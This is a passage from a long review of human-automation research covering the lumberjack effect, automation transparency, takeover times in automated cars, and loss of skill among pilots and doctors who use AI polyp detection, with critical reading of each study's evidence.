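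**How the study measured awareness.** After each session, operators rated how important eight plant readings had been, and the researchers counted how often these ratings agreed with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues point out that knowing a valve matters is different from knowing whether it is open. Endsley adds that because operators answered after the session, they might already have worked out what had happened.

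Jamieson and Skraaning reply that nobody has a fully validated measure of awareness for process control, and that pausing a simulation to ask questions can disrupt the work. They substituted their questionnaire for an eye-tracking method, which had correlated moderately with an established test, because the questionnaire took fewer resources. That does not show that it measures what operators know from moment to moment, so the improvement in awareness is their least secure finding. They are right, though, that the meta-analysis also used a broad definition of awareness.

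Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that statistical power may have been somewhat low, and added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. With a reported power of 0.94, they again found no effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). Power is the chance of detecting an effect of a particular size, so a large effect is unlikely but a smaller one is still possible.

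Loft recommends Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypothesis of an effect with how well they fit the hypothesis of no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning worry that the result would depend on researchers' prior beliefs about each hypothesis.

Endsley notes that every session contained a stuck valve, so crews would hardly have been surprised after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that they randomised the order of the conditions, and that crews still varied in whether and when they thought of the block valve. Randomising the order stops surprise from favouring one condition on average, but only the fault in each crew's first session could be surprising, which leaves eight sessions spread across four conditions. Wickens expects automation to harm performance most at the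 first failure, so this is a serious weakness in the finding that crews coped equally well.

The study did not measure how well crews did when nothing went wrong, so it tested only half of the trade-off. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes an earlier experiment at a French simulator that measured routine performance as well. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or performance during failures. But the participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and could ignore the procedure system, and judging by the statistics, there were only six of them.

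In the main study, operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty and poorer cooperation with the system as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight, and Loft agrees, because experts may sense that an unexpected event would push them past their capacity. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that the operators may have disliked an unfamiliar system or been influenced by what the researchers expected. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. The ratings are a reason to test the crews with harder failures, but they do not show that the crews performed worse.

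### Where the claim should hold

Endsley argues more broadly that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic: more automation makes a bad response to failure more likely, and a few experiments that don't find the effect cannot refute that. She expects it to be stronger with factors such as continuous control tasks, competing work, and displays that hide what the automation is doing. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the model, as its supporters state it, predicts the effect everywhere. They want its supporters to either demonstrate the effect in realistic settings or revise the model.

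Endsley's list amounts to such a revision, and researchers can test it. One item on it, competing tasks, does not fit the evidence well. Endsley and Kiris found the effect when participants had only one task, and the meta-analysis found no sign that the number of tasks mattered. Jamieson and Skraaning also say that their crews had plenty of other work. Competing tasks clearly make people miss failures in monitoring experiments, but they do not seem necessary for the lumberjack effect.

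The other studies of non-students are too small to be conclusive, but Endsley points out that their results tend to go in the predicted direction. In Metzger and Parasuraman's study, 20 controllers tended to do better by hand than with a conflict detector that had become unreliable (*p* = 0.14). In a study of drone routing with six Air Force personnel who were new to the task, higher automation tended to slow people down when it was unreliable (*p* = 0.16). Such results are weak evidence for the effect rather than evidence against it.

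She also cites real accidents, classifying 58% of the 26 aviation accidents and incidents on a list by Gawron as problems of awareness or being out of the loop. But a list of cases where automation went badly cannot show whether crews with less automation would have handled the same events better.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can assign a degree of automation to a whole plant. Their 2018 slides describe six realistic scenarios from a 1998 experiment that a team of experts had classified by level of automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification by counting and timing what the plant's automatic devices did, they could get almost any result, depending on the formula. They also report that several airlines ranked their autopilot functions in a fixed hierarchy, then abandoned it because pilots select the functions independently and combine them in different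 ways.

This limits where the lumberjack claim can apply. It can still predict the difference between two versions of one aid, such as a guidance line and an autopilot that follows the line, but it is little help in judging whether one control room is more automated than another.

### Failures that operators can learn to expect

Loft complains that most experiments schedule failures at random, which leaves participants no pattern to learn. An air traffic controller at work might learn that a conflict detector does badly with climbing aircraft, and watch those more closely. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate the trade-off for experienced people who know the automation's weak points.

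Most experiments also present several failures in one session, which probably has the opposite effect. People detect later failures better than the first, and the supervisor of a very reliable system may go years without seeing a failure. Nobody has measured how much these two biases offset each other. A fairer test would give operators time to learn when a system tends to fail and then present one failure that fits the pattern and one that does not.

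### Showing what the automation is doing

If people handle failures badly because they have lost track of the situation, better information might help them while keeping the benefits of a high degree of automation. Automation transparency means making a system's goals, activities and effects visible to its users. One widely used model distinguishes three levels. At the first, the display shows the system's goal. The second adds the reasons for a recommended action, and the third adds the predicted outcome and how uncertain that prediction is. At the third level, a drone-planning system might show its chosen route, the fuel and weather data behind the choice, and the chance that the drone will arrive on time.

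Lowering the degree of automation makes failures less harmful but sacrifices some of the benefit, so Wickens asks whether transparency could reduce the harm without that loss. He reports on 48 people with air traffic control experience who used a program that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The program was right for several blocks of trials, then advised a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft into conflict with another. Half of the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft's heights in profile, which the usual map-like radar screen does not show.

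The first failure hurt both groups, but it hurt the group with the height display much less. That group also did slightly better while the program was right and answered more questions about the airspace correctly.

This result is encouraging, but the display showed the traffic and not the program's reasoning. Wickens counts a clear view of the raw data as transparency, though that view might have helped controllers just as much without automation. Some of the awareness questions were about the relative height of aircraft, which the display showed directly. The experiment also did not test failures of a less automated aid, so it cannot show whether transparency narrows the gap between low and high degrees of automation. Wickens says the full experiment has yet to be done.

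Skraaning and Jamieson have tested transparency in the setting where they did not find the lumberjack effect. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) covers three studies with licensed crews in full-scope simulators. The first two showed crews what the plant's basic automatic devices were doing, such as the controllers that hold temperatures and pressures steady and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. The paper reports benefits, but Skraaning and Jamieson have called for less exuberance about transparency and say that researchers often use the term vaguely.

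Endsley and Loft are more optimistic and cite experiments and reviews in which transparency improved awareness or recovery from failures. Loft observes that in many of these studies the automation works as designed but gives bad advice because a commander has changed the goal or fog has closed a route. Transparency suits such cases because an operator who knows about the fog can see that the plan assumes a clear road and reject it. But when a sensor is wrong and the operator has no other source of information, an explanation based on the false reading may only make the bad advice more convincing.

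Hiding what the automation is doing is dangerous. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* calls the two crashes a catastrophic failure of transparency and draws lessons from them for nuclear plants. But people also need time to use what the system shows them. The air traffic participants could consider a recommendation before accepting it, whereas a driver whose car is leaving its lane may have to steer before reading an explanation.

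## How long it takes to resume manual control

When a car's automation fails, the driver may have only a few seconds to act. Researchers have measured how people take back control more closely in driving than in any other field. Their experiments cover two kinds of car. In a partly automated car, which SAE International calls Level 2, the system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and remains responsible for the driving. In a conditionally automated car, Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film but must take over when the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a dashboard message.

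Takeover time runs from the takeover request, or from the failure if the car issues no request, to the driver's first effective action. Experimenters usually measure the time budget from the same starting point to when the car would hit the obstacle at its current speed. This overstates how long the driver has to act, because a driver who starts braking at the last instant still crashes.

### First touch and stable control

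Researchers disagree about which driver action marks the return to manual control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, found that some count the moment when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, and others the first deliberate steering or braking. The review uses deliberate action, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The time people take to put their hands on the wheel varies little between situations, possibly because the movement is close to a reflex, so it is a poor measure of whether they understand what is happening.

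The process continues after a driver begins to steer deliberately. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) separates preparation, when drivers look up, put their hands on the wheel and switch the system off, from the manoeuvre, when they avoid the hazard and steady the car. A driver can prepare quickly and then steer badly. When Christian Gold and colleagues in Munich gave simulator drivers 5 or 7 seconds to avoid an obstacle, some left their lane or steered late, and their accelerations were two to three times as strong as those of people who had been driving by hand.

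The timing of the takeover request may explain part of that difference. In most simulator studies, the request comes at the moment the hazard appears, so someone in an automated car has to look up and find the wheel while someone driving by hand can respond at once. Pipkorn gave 17 drivers on a test track a request 5 to 6 seconds before the car in front changed lane and revealed a road-works zone. They drove through the cones about as well as they did after driving by hand.

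### Typical times

A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Liang and colleagues, covered 520 takeover cases and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because researchers define takeover time differently. Liang and colleagues also calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers were probably trained and already watching the road, so the figure is a poor estimate of how quickly a driver watching a film would take over.

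The review lists results from several experiments that changed one condition at a time. The table gives some of them.

| What differed | Faster condition | Slower condition |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, for younger drivers with no other task | Light: 2.58 seconds | Heavy: 3.52 seconds |
| A phone conversation, for younger drivers in light traffic | No call: 2.58 seconds | On a call: 2.76 seconds |
| Age, for drivers who were reading | Younger: 3.61 seconds | Older: 4.33 seconds |
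| The warning, for drivers watching a video | Sound and visual signal: 1.97 seconds | Visual signal only: 2.42 seconds |

Heavy traffic added almost a second, and the phone call added much less. The difference between age groups is not reliable, since the experiment that varied traffic found no significant effect of age. People mostly responded faster to warnings that combined two signals, such as a sound and a vibration, than to a single signal, but adding a third did not help. In the experiment on warnings, people on the phone responded 0.1 to 0.3 seconds slower than people watching a video with every type of warning, although only the video took their eyes off the road.

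In a simulator experiment by Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), *When Context Dominates*, the situation on the road also mattered more than distraction. Drivers faced either a pedestrian or a crash ahead while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or doing a memory task. The pedestrian led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, while the tasks had smaller effects on how people controlled the car. Preventing phone use therefore addresses one of the weaker influences, at least among tasks that leave the eyes free.

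### Why the average misleads

Most drivers take over within a few seconds, but a few take much longer, and the average hides them. Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow the normal bell curve. Let the median be 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms 0.5. The share of drivers who need longer than *t* seconds is

*P*(*T* > *t*) = 1 − Φ(ln(*t* / 2.5) / 0.5)

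where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a budget of 7 seconds, ln(7 / 2.5) is 1.03, and dividing by 0.5 gives 2.06, so about 2% of drivers miss it. The average of this distribution is 2.8 seconds, which is close to the meta-analysis's figure and might suggest that 7 seconds is ample.

At 120 km/h, a car travels 33 metres every second. It covers 83 metres in the median takeover time and 233 metres in a 7-second budget. Hard braking on a dry surface, at 8 metres per second squared, stops the car in 69 metres. To stop before the obstacle, a driver must therefore start braking at least 2.1 seconds before the car would otherwise reach it, which leaves 4.9 of the 7 seconds to take over. About 9% of drivers in this example would start too late.

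| Time budget | Distance at 120 km/h | Drivers who have not acted when the car reaches the obstacle | Drivers who start braking too late to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 167 metres | 8% | 38% |
| 7 seconds | 233 metres | 2% | 9% |
| 10 seconds | 333 metres | 0.3% | 1% |
| 15 seconds | 500 metres | 0.02% | 0.05% |

The example is only a rough guide. The spread of its takeover times, relative to their average, is towards the upper end of what the experiments in the review found, so it may include too many slow drivers. It also uses the same takeover times for every budget, but people respond faster when they have less time. A review by McDonald and colleagues estimated that each extra second of budget lengthens takeover time by 0.27 seconds. The figures for 5 seconds are therefore probably too pessimistic. Drivers who respond late can also avoid some crashes by changing lane, if the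 next lane is empty. On the other hand, the slowest real drivers may be asleep or ill, and a smooth curve based on alert volunteers leaves them out.

### How much warning to give

Many experiments use 7 seconds, which has become a sort of default, although some researchers who tested it doubt that it is enough. Studies in the review recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of the eleven studies the review tabulates, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the researchers could not tell whether more time would have been better.

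Giving drivers very long notice to take over can also cause problems. If they look up and see nothing wrong, they may treat the request as a false alarm and ignore it. One study tested notice of up to 60 seconds and found 10 seconds acceptable for both safety and efficiency, but a group of older people in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15. The car's sensors also limit how much notice it can give. At 120 km/h, a car must detect an unexpected obstacle from 333 metres away to give ten seconds' notice.

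Liang and colleagues propose that cars should set the time budget for each driver and situation by predicting the takeover time and adding a buffer to cover prediction errors and the manoeuvre itself. When they subtracted typical takeover times from the recommended budgets, the average buffer was 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time. They expect outcomes to improve as the budget grows, then decline slowly once it is longer than necessary, but they based this on a qualitative reading of the literature and have not yet tested it.

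The scheme also depends on good predictions. Researchers have widely tested sensors in the wheel and pedals, which can show whether a driver is physically ready. The review's text describes cameras that track where drivers look as consistently validated, but its table lists them as an emerging method. Heart-rate monitors and similar devices are even less reliable, because movement disturbs their readings.

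### Announced and silent failures

Two experiments by researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars show how much a takeover request can matter. Volunteers on a test track near Gothenburg followed a lead car for 30 minutes in cars that seemed to drive themselves. The lead car then suddenly changed lane, revealing an object about three seconds ahead that the automation did nothing to avoid.

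In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the responses of 76 drivers who were supervising a partly automated car and received no warning. The researchers had told the drivers beforehand that the system might not handle objects in the lane and that they should intervene when necessary. The car, travelling at up to 70 km/h, approached either a stationary inflatable car or a garbage bag. Victor and Tivesten report in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* that 21 of the 76 drivers crashed, even though their eyes were on the object.

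The researchers required 30 of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. These drivers saw a reminder if they let go for more than 5 seconds, and after 10 seconds they also heard a sound. The rule made no difference to how often drivers crashed or when they began to steer. Drivers who crashed reacted later than the others at every stage, and some had not put their hands on the wheel by the time of the collision. The inflatable car surprised drivers sooner than the bag did, but they did not steer any earlier.

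Nearly all the drivers who crashed (95%) said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. Drivers who had just hit the obstacle may have described their earlier expectations differently from those who had just avoided it. But their answers do explain why the hands-on rule failed, because a driver who sees the object and believes that the car will steer round it has no reason to turn the wheel.

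Pipkorn and colleagues call the event an unannounced system limitation because they had warned drivers about it, but by the functional definition it was a silent failure.

In the other experiment, *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) repeated the event with 48 drivers. Fifteen used ordinary adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead but leaves the steering to the driver. The other 33 rode in a car that seemed fully responsible for the driving, and could use a phone or tablet until they received a takeover request. The request came either 18 or 9 seconds before the car would reach the object, and none of the 48 drivers crashed.

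Drivers took about the same time to look at the dashboard and the road, stop what they were doing, put their hands on the wheel and switch the automation off, whichever request they received. Those with 18 seconds braked earlier, in some cases before they could see the object. Drivers had to hold down two buttons to take over, and a voice then told them to drive the car. The researchers think this made it clear who was responsible, which supervising drivers in the earlier experiment may not have understood.

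If those 33 drivers had been as likely to crash as the 76 in the earlier experiment, the chance that none would crash is less than 1 in 40,000. The difference is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the experiments do not separate the effect of the extra time from that of the clearer responsibility. They also provide little information about the slowest drivers. If 2% of people would crash after a request, a group of 33 has an even chance of including none of them. The volunteers in the later experiment all worked for Volvo Cars, though not on automated driving. The car could give early notice only because the experimenters had put the object there, whereas on the road a system cannot warn drivers about an object it has not detected.

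A silent failure can be more dangerous when it is partial. *Driver performance in the presence of adaptive cruise control related failures* (Nilsson, Strand and colleagues, 2013) tested 48 drivers in a simulator whose cruise control failed while the car in front braked to a halt. When the system did not brake at all, 14% of drivers hit the car ahead, compared with 43% when it braked too weakly, even though weak braking gave them 8 to 9 seconds before a collision instead of just over 5.

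The likely reason is that weak braking looked like the system working normally, so drivers waited to see whether it would be enough. A longer time budget helps only drivers who know they need to take over. The weak braking did reduce the speed of some impacts, so designers face a difficult choice between switching off a faulty system and letting it do what it still can. Each driver experienced two of the four kinds of failure, so each percentage is based on only about two dozen people.

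### Displays for silent failures

If the car cannot detect its own failure, a display of what it has detected might let the driver do so. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator, who faced silent failures in situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Depending on their group, drivers saw coloured boxes projected around the objects the system had detected, a line showing its planned path, both, or neither. With these displays, drivers had to notice that the hazard had no box or that the planned path ran into it.

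Drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed, or about 15%, and the displays had no significant direct effect on that rate. The researchers argue that the displays helped indirectly, because drivers who had them reported better situation awareness, and drivers with better awareness were more likely to take over. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, so those who had just braked in time may well have rated it higher for that reason. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

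The boxes raised reported awareness the most, and adding the planned path to them lowered it, perhaps because the view became cluttered. The planned path mainly raised trust. In the Chalmers experiment, only high-trust drivers crashed, so a display that makes people trust a car more without helping them catch its mistakes could do harm.

Lighting and visibility had much larger effects than the displays. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds later when something initially hid the hazard. The paper is inconsistent about awareness at night, because its results show lower awareness but its discussion describes higher awareness as a sign of extra vigilance.

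The 85% success rate is also generous. A takeover counted as a success if the driver turned the wheel or pressed the brake far enough, and the simulation then skipped to the next part of the route. On average, drivers had 1.1 seconds left. At 50 km/h a car covers 15 metres in that time and needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking, so some of the recorded successes would probably have been collisions. Unlike real drivers, the participants had also practised a silent failure before the test and then experienced several in one drive.

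### Monitoring the driver

Many cars now use sensors to check whether the driver is ready to take over. A sensor in the steering wheel can detect hands or small steering movements, and a camera can follow the driver's eyes. When the driver lets go or looks away for too long, the car issues a reminder, then a stronger one if the driver ignores it.

A researcher in the back seat timed the Chalmers drivers' glances on video and reminded them when they looked away too long or too often, but 28% still crashed. Those who crashed were more likely to have looked at the road too little, stared fixedly at its centre, or responded slowly to reminders before the event. Looking too little was the most common of these signs, found in 70% of the drivers who crashed. A monitoring system could use the signs to identify drivers at risk well before a failure. However, the researchers found them by looking back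 at drivers whose outcomes they already knew, which doesn't show how many attentive drivers would trigger the same warnings.

Monitoring a driver's hands and eyes can confirm that the driver is looking at an object, but not that the driver realises the car will hit it. The drivers who crashed while looking at the object had not realised this.

Stronger requirements may work for other failures. Pipkorn contrasts the Chalmers result with a study in which the car drifted silently out of its lane and drivers who had ignored reminders to watch the road were required to put their hands on the wheel. She suggests that hands on the wheel may help more when the car steers wrongly, since drivers may feel the movement, than when it drives straight towards something. She also proposes asking progressively more of drivers who seem inattentive, from resting their hands on the wheel to steering against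 the system, but nobody had tested this on the cut-out event when she wrote.

### Stepping down to supervised driving

A car that is unsure about a situation can keep driving and prompt the driver to watch, rather than hand over the whole task. This temporarily turns conditional automation into partial automation. Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested this in *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, a simulator study with 32 drivers. The drivers did a task on a screen until the car prompted them to monitor it, 6 seconds before it reached a possible hazard, such as a person standing beside a broken-down car. In two of the six situations, the hazard moved into the lane 2 seconds after the prompt, which left the driver 4 seconds.

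Drivers who only watched the road failed to intervene in 10 of 33 cases, while those who also had their hands on the wheel failed in 2 of 20. Every driver in a comparison group that drove manually throughout avoided the hazard. The difference between the first two groups could be chance (*p* = 0.087). It could also reflect caution. Some drivers had not followed their instructions, so Gold and colleagues sorted them by what they did, and the more cautious drivers may have chosen to hold the wheel. The Chalmers researchers assigned drivers to the hands-on rule, so their finding of no benefit is stronger evidence for this kind of hazard.

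Drivers who did intervene started 2.11 seconds after the hazard moved, compared with 1.70 seconds for people driving by hand, so two seconds of watching had not made them fully ready to respond. Drivers rated the prompt as comfortable and useful but not very safe, and most would rather receive it sometimes than always have to take over completely. Some of those who did nothing had expected the car to deal with the hazard. A prompt to watch leaves the car in control, so it creates uncertainty about who should act, which a takeover request would remove. Such a prompt seems suitable only where the car can still brake by itself if the driver does not.

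### When the driver does not respond

Even with a generous budget and a clear request, some drivers will not take over. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, sets out what a conditionally automated car must then do. Pipkorn describes the sequence as it stood in the 2020 draft:

1. The system issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. It does so for events it knew about when the driver switched it on, such as the end of a permitted stretch of road, and for unexpected ones, such as road works.
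2. The system waits for the driver to take over by switching it off.
3. If the driver has not done so, the system begins an automatic manoeuvre to reduce the risk, no earlier than 10 seconds after the request.

In the lognormal example, only 0.3% of drivers take longer than 10 seconds, so most of those who reach the last step would be asleep, ill or unaware of the request. The manoeuvre protects these drivers, whom laboratory averages leave out, but whether a stopped car is safe depends on where it stops. The waiting period is useful only if the system recognises the problem early enough. Pipkorn points out that the draft assumes it can do so more than 10 seconds ahead, which means more than 167 metres at 60 km/h and 333 metres at 120 km/h.

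In a partly automated car, the driver is responsible throughout and has to notice problems without a request to take over. European rules from 2017 required a visual warning after 15 seconds with hands off the wheel and an added sound after 30 seconds, while most US states did not specifically prohibit hands-off driving. The reminders in the Chalmers experiment came sooner, after 5 and 10 seconds, and did not prevent the crashes. A fully automated car, at SAE Levels 4 and 5, has to reach a safe state without the driver's help. A conditionally automated car, which falls between the two, gives the driver 10 seconds to take over before it carries out its own manoeuvre, which also complicates legal responsibility after a request.

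## Keeping the skill to do the task by hand

Ten seconds' notice is enough only for a driver who can still drive. Most drivers stay in practice because their cars do the work only some of the time, but a pilot, a doctor or a programmer may leave a task to a machine for years. Bainbridge predicted that such people would lose the skill to take over. Later writers often call this deskilling, a word that covers three separate problems:

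- A skill fades because a person stops using it.
- A skill never forms because a machine was already doing the task when the person was learning.
- A person still has the skill but is not ready to use it when the machine stops, because their attention or effort has dropped.

NASA slides on airline accidents similarly divide the causes into crews losing awareness of what was happening, skills that had atrophied, and skills pilots had never really acquired. Practice restores a faded skill, and someone who never learned the task needs a full course, but neither may help an expert who has stopped paying attention. One poor performance without the machine does not show which problem a person has, but the speed of recovery is a better indication. An inattentive expert should do well again almost at once, and a rusty one after a few sessions.

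### Pilots and air traffic controllers

How fast people forget depends on the kind of skill. In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots still scanned the instruments and handled the controls well, but their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures and tracking the remaining steps, had deteriorated significantly. American rules make a similar distinction. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly under visual rules without passengers, but loses the right to fly under instrument rules after six months.

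Airline pilots are in a different position because they fly constantly, but automation does most of the flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, 623 of them in the previous year. They used different amounts of automation to fly arrivals, approaches and missed approaches, in which a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away.

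The pilots studied by Casner and colleagues mostly kept their hand-flying skills. During arrivals, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases with the autopilot on, and in 7 of 48 with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers described the remaining weakness as rustiness. Speed control during missed approaches was worst with partial automation. Pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic thrust on, compared with 2 of 32 when they did everything themselves. Because pilots made similar errors during arrivals, the researchers suspected that they did not fully understand how the automatic thrust behaves when the autopilot is off.

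The pilots did much worse at navigation. They had to find their way using radio beacons, without the flight management computer that normally follows the route and shows the aircraft on a map.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
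| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without making any of the errors the researchers recorded. The others could work the equipment, but they did not keep checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what came next. None of them said they ever practised this kind of navigation.

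The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the usual warnings. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but about a third did not compare a faulty altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones in the cockpit. When the researchers blocked the probes that measure airspeed, as ice did on Air France 447, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning sounded. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but half of the pilots went on to trigger it between 4 and 13 times.

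These results fit the idea that the pilots' skills had faded, but they do not prove it. Nobody had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers, and the study had no comparison group from less automated aircraft. Inattention could also explain some of the errors. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether their thoughts were on the flight, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following the automation's work and so lost the skill, but distraction that day would produce the same correlation even if their skills were intact. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

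Recent practice made no detectable difference to how well the pilots flew by hand during arrivals and approaches. This comparison was weak because 11 of the 16 sometimes practised with the autopilot off, and only two sometimes practised with the flight director off as well. Casner and colleagues note that a 2010 study by Ebbatson and colleagues, which related airline pilots' handling to their recent flying experience, also found some rustiness. An airline could not work out from either result how many hours of manual flying its pilots need.

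Air traffic controllers also report losing manual skills. Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers in South Africa, Europe, North America and elsewhere for a doctorate in aviation law. In an allAfrica article, she lists complacency, overreliance and diminishing manual skills among her main findings, and says automation failures increased controllers' workload. She warns that controllers may no longer have the experience to work procedurally, using position reports and timing to keep aircraft apart when radar is unavailable. Some of the problems she describes had other causes, such as procedures written for the old systems and training that did not prepare controllers for the new ones.

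The article gives no percentages or number of respondents, and the survey relied on controllers' own accounts of themselves and their work. People can overestimate or underestimate their own skills. Hendrikse began her research after South African general aviation accidents rose by 69% in 2021–2022, but that figure is weak evidence about automation because the comparison year fell during the pandemic.

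### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Hospital records are a better test, because they show how the same doctors did before and after they started working with an AI system. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The AI systems in these studies mark suspicious areas on the doctor's screen while the camera is moving.

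*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date. It compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

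The doctors' skill probably did not fade from disuse, because they had used the AI for only about three months and still did nearly half of their examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors had become less motivated, less focused and less inclined to take responsibility when the AI was off. If so, the doctors still had the skill but were not fully using it.

The drop may also have had nothing to do with AI. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers counted 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first, even though they excluded the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the records did not include how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The patients in the second period were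 also younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, and the adjustment for age only separated people under 60 from those who were older.

The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which was more than on days without AI but less than before they started using it. If the AI had helped on some days and caused complacency on others, the rate on days with AI should have been higher than the original rate. The doctors' own searching may have weakened so much that the AI could not make up for it, or something else may have lowered detection on every day. The difference from the original rate could also be chance.

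Much of the decline came from the five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops. The researchers acknowledge that this may be partly because unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which patients in the second period were examined without AI.

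A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

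| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after it stopped using the AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 seems unlikely for them. But the AI had not helped these doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. The result for the seven less experienced doctors is less certain, because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The group was also still learning, which could have hidden a loss.

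Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish drop may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would ease concern about permanent harm more than concern about failures, because people have to work without a system as soon as it breaks down. Neither study measured the first few examinations after an AI system unexpectedly became unavailable.

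*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy units. The study analysed 4,712 examinations, half with AI and half without, matched for similar patients. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve, and the others did not change significantly. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered one centre and that developers of the AI system were on the research team. Three more years of experience could also have offset some loss of skill.

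Detection rates may also miss what matters most to patients. A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI. The letter suggests that the AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, the problem would occur while the AI is on, and the doctors' unaided skill could still be fine.

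Whether a loss of this size would matter depends on how often doctors work without the machine. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, or 8 points. Suppose that this gain is real and that the whole Polish drop of 6 points is also due to AI. If a clinic uses AI in a proportion *p* of its examinations, the average detection rate rises when

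8*p* > 6(1 − *p*)

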